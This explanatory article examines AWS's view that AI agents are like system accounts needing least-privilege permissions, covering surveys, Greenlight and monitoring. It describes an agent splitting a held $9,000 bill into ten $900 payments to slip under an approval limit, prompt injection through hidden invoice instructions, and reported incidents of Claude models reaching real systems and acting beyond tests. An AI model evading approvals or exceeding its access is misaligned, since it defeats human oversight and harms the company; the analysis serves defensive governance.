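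A project with no security component of its own may still run on a network with encryption and multi-factor authentication, so to say such projects "aren't being secured" is probably too strong. The survey is better evidence that companies rarely planned for security in their first AI projects. Nearly 70 percent of the executives said innovation came before security, although 82 percent called secure and trustworthy AI essential to their business. IBM and AWS both sell products that address the problem.

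Later surveys asked different questions but suggest that the problem persisted. An AWS survey of 3,739 senior IT decision-makers found that organisations ranked generative AI above security in their 2025 spending. Georgia CEO's *New IBM Study Finds CIOs & CTOs Face Growing AI Control Gap* (2026) reported in June that 70 percent of the 2,000 technology executives IBM surveyed said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track.

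The 2024 study is more useful on who should secure what, extending the shared responsibility model to three ways of using generative AI. A company that buys a finished chatbot mainly has to control who uses it and what data they enter. A company that builds an application on someone else's model must also protect the connections to that model and watch for unexpected behaviour. A company that trains its own model has to secure the training data and the model as well.

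In AWS's *Adam Selipsky on Security Culture, Gen AI, and Customer-Obsessed Decision Making*, an undated interview, Selipsky told Rodgers that customers should expect "exactly the same level of security" from generative AI as from any other service. He was astonished that some early chatbots had come out with no real security model, which led many companies to ban them. Rodgers mostly asked questions, but his later advice on agents starts from the same expectation.

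The same level of security may still require new methods. The IBM and AWS study describes prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates a model into doing something its developers did not intend. For example, an attacker could hide an instruction in a document that the model reads. Encrypting the document and restricting access to it would not remove that risk.

In AWS's *Scaling Security Operations in the Age of AI*, Rodgers and Tom Avant, director of AWS Security Operations, also discussed how AI tools might change the way security teams monitor access and detect threats.

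### Agents as accounts

Rodgers explained his approach to agents most fully in an interview at CrowdStrike's Fal.Con conference in September 2025. AWS sponsored the interview, but SiliconANGLE says sponsors have no editorial control, and co-host Dave Vellante challenged Rodgers's main claim.

When Vellante asked what managing agents instead of people would mean for security, Rodgers told theCUBE that an agent is "really no different than a human account or a system account". A system account is a login for a program, such as one that backs up a company's files every night. Companies have long applied least privilege to these accounts, giving each one only the access it needs, and Rodgers thinks they should do the same with agents.

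He expected companies to start agents on specific tasks with "very narrow sets of permissions". They would monitor each agent and give it more access once it had behaved as expected. They would also include agents in their entitlement reviews, the periodic checks of who and what has access to which systems, and whether they still need it. Regulated businesses already must do these reviews for their staff. If the logs showed that an agent had done something nobody predicted, the company would revisit its rules.

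This advice is practical because a company can follow it with the staff and tools it already has, but it relies on work that many companies do badly. Verizon's data on suppliers showed how long wrongly set permissions can stay in place, and a heavily used AI agent could misuse such a permission thousands of times before anyone corrected it.

Rodgers also recommended Guardrails, the safeguards AWS had added to Bedrock. They can check a model's answers for hallucinations (false statements the model makes up) and remove personal data. He argued that companies can experiment faster with these checks. But an agent could pay the wrong supplier without making a false statement or revealing anyone's data, so a company that uses Guardrails still has to restrict what its agents can do.

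Rodgers said AWS was "the first to achieve ISO 42001", which he offered as evidence of its discipline. He seems to have meant the first cloud provider, since he added that the others had followed. Whether AWS was first matters little to a customer choosing a provider now. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Certification gives customers some assurance about AWS's management, but it does not show that a particular agent is safe or cover agents that customers build themselves.

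People who review AI agents need to understand the work, which is one reason to keep hiring junior staff. Rodgers said AWS could "perhaps" automate much of what its most junior security analysts do, but it wants them to learn to fix problems by hand so they can become senior investigators. Many of its tools therefore assist the analyst, for example by listing five things to check on a certain type of ticket. He expects AI to take over the kind of work done by people who only want to follow instructions.

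### An illustration: the invoice agent

A company might use an AI agent to handle invoices. At first, the agent can read one mailbox, look up purchase orders and draft payments. It cannot send money or change a supplier's bank details, and an employee approves every draft.

After three months, the company reviews the agent's access and log. All 200 drafts were correct, but the agent opened a folder of employment contracts that someone had shared too widely. The reviewers remove its access to the folder, as they would for a temporary clerk. They then let the agent pay approved suppliers up to $1,000 at a time without sign-off.

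The 200 correct drafts are weaker evidence than they seem. An agent that made random mistakes on 1.5 percent of invoices would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting 200 in a row right. The company would need about 3,000 correct drafts in a row to rule out an error rate above 0.1 percent with the same confidence. Even then, the record would be a poor guide if the invoices changed or the company switched to a different AI model.

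Now suppose the agent has instructions to clear overdue bills quickly and finds one for $9,000. The manager who approves large payments is holding the bill because the goods never arrived. The agent splits it into ten payments of $900. Each payment is below the limit and goes to an approved supplier, so the agent's permissions allow all ten. A dishonest supplier might get the same result by hiding instructions in the invoice.

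The company could prevent this by limiting the daily total for each supplier and requiring proof of delivery. Human employees can split bills too, so a good finance department may already have such rules. Rodgers's comparison works well here if the company applies those rules to the agent, along with the usual limits on which systems it can open.

### How agents differ from other accounts

Vellante objected that a person who doesn't know how to do something can walk down the hallway and ask. He wondered whether agents would eventually know enough not to need help, or whether a human would always be needed. Rodgers said it was too early to tell. He recalled that 15 years earlier, companies had asked similar questions about the cloud, such as where their data was and whether they could secure it. He accepted that agents "take it one step further", but thought the basics of security would still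 apply.

That does not fully answer the objection. A company moving to the cloud had to trust another company with its data, but its programs still followed the steps their programmers had written. Kelly (2026) reported in *Trust and security top of mind* that Garman, speaking at AWS's re:Invent conference in December 2026, said agents are flexible because people instruct them "with intentions and goals". An agent chooses at least some of its own steps, so its permissions show only what it could do, unlike those of a backup program, which are a good guide to what the program will do.

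In this respect an agent is more like an employee. But an employee can lose a job or go to prison for stealing, and may refuse an instruction that seems wrong. A company that gives an agent an employee's permissions cannot count on the same restraints.

In an undated interview with Rodgers for AWS, Mike Britton, chief information officer of Abnormal AI, worried about whether agents would respect access limits when companies connected them to other tools and shared data. Another security chief had asked him how a company would know that a supplier had switched on agents inside its systems. Rodgers replied that this was a very old problem, "who is doing what when", except that the actor was no longer human.

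His answer fits the supplier problem well, because a company that gives each supplier a separate account and keeps good logs has a chance of noticing new activity.

Britton then pointed out that humans are not involved when agents deal with other agents, and asked how to protect a company from rogue agents. Neither he nor Rodgers explained how to solve the problem, but Britton said such challenges were why he loved security, and Rodgers agreed that it was "never boring".

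It is harder to establish who is behind an action when one agent makes requests of another. For example, an invoice agent with no access to payroll might ask a human resources agent for an employee's salary. An ordinary log could show only that the human resources agent read a file it was allowed to read. The company would also need a record of which agent made the request and which person, if any, authorised it.

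Amy Herzog, AWS's CISO, may have had problems like this in mind. In its description of the March 2026 podcast episode, AWS said Herzog would explore why agentic AI "demands a rethink of identity", but did not give the reasons. The phrase seems to conflict with Rodgers's "no different", but the two views could be compatible if Herzog wants better ways to identify agents so that companies can apply the old rules to them. AWS also advertised a talk by Herzog titled "The Old Security Playbook Is Dead", but promised it would show how AWS runs "proven fundamentals at machine speed".

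### What access limits can prevent

Incidents during tests of AI models in 2026 offer some evidence of how much access limits can achieve. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

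A network that was really closed would have prevented all four incidents, which supports Rodgers's emphasis on access. McKerchar drew a similar lesson in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos published the day after Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents. He argued that the basics of cybersecurity "still decide the outcome".

Four days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a case that fits this argument less well. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet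 access by default in such tests. A business can't always withhold access, because an agent that pays invoices needs a way to send money.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two problems with the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Access limits address the security failure and can reduce the damage from the behavioural problems, but they do not make a model less willing to cause harm with the access it has.

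These tests are a poor guide to how often a business agent would misbehave, because they involved hacking tasks and the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, although it has arranged for METR to investigate the four incidents independently.

The incidents also show how difficult monitoring can be. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed some tests in which the models had internet access. It found the fourth incident, from January, only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. A company with a few agents could read their logs itself, but one with thousands would probably also need AI to check them.

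Rodgers's advice is about external controls on AI agents. None of the sources used here quotes him on misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) or on catastrophic risk from AI.

### AWS's position in December 2026

At re:Invent in December 2026, AWS announced Greenlight, a service to keep agents within limits that customers set. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Garman said a lack of trust was stopping customers from putting agents to work. He calculated that an agent with an error rate of 0.1 percent per step would have only about a 35 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly.

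An agent that is right 99.9 percent of the time at each step has about a 37 percent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of completing a 1,000-step task, assuming that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task. This estimate is too pessimistic if the agent can notice and correct its mistakes. Even so, giving agents more access as they prove reliable has a weakness, because an agent this accurate could easily pass a review and still fail at a long task.

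Greenlight turns a customer's plain-language policies into fixed rules for what an agent may do. It then uses automated reasoning, a way of checking rules by mathematical proof, to find gaps and conflicts. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that these include combinations of access that could let an agent do something the customer did not intend.

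John Furrier, an analyst at theCUBE Research, called Greenlight the most important launch of the week, saying it would let companies prove that agents would not touch sensitive data. *AWS re:Invent takeaways* (Faye, 2026) reported his view and disclosed that theCUBE was a paid media partner of the event. Greenlight was still in preview, so companies had little experience of how well it worked.

Greenlight goes further than Rodgers did in 2025, but it takes the same approach of setting limits outside the agent. In the invoice example, a fixed rule on each supplier's daily total could block the split payments regardless of why the agent made them. Someone who understands the business still has to set that rule. Garman told AWS's partners that customers would need their help with this.
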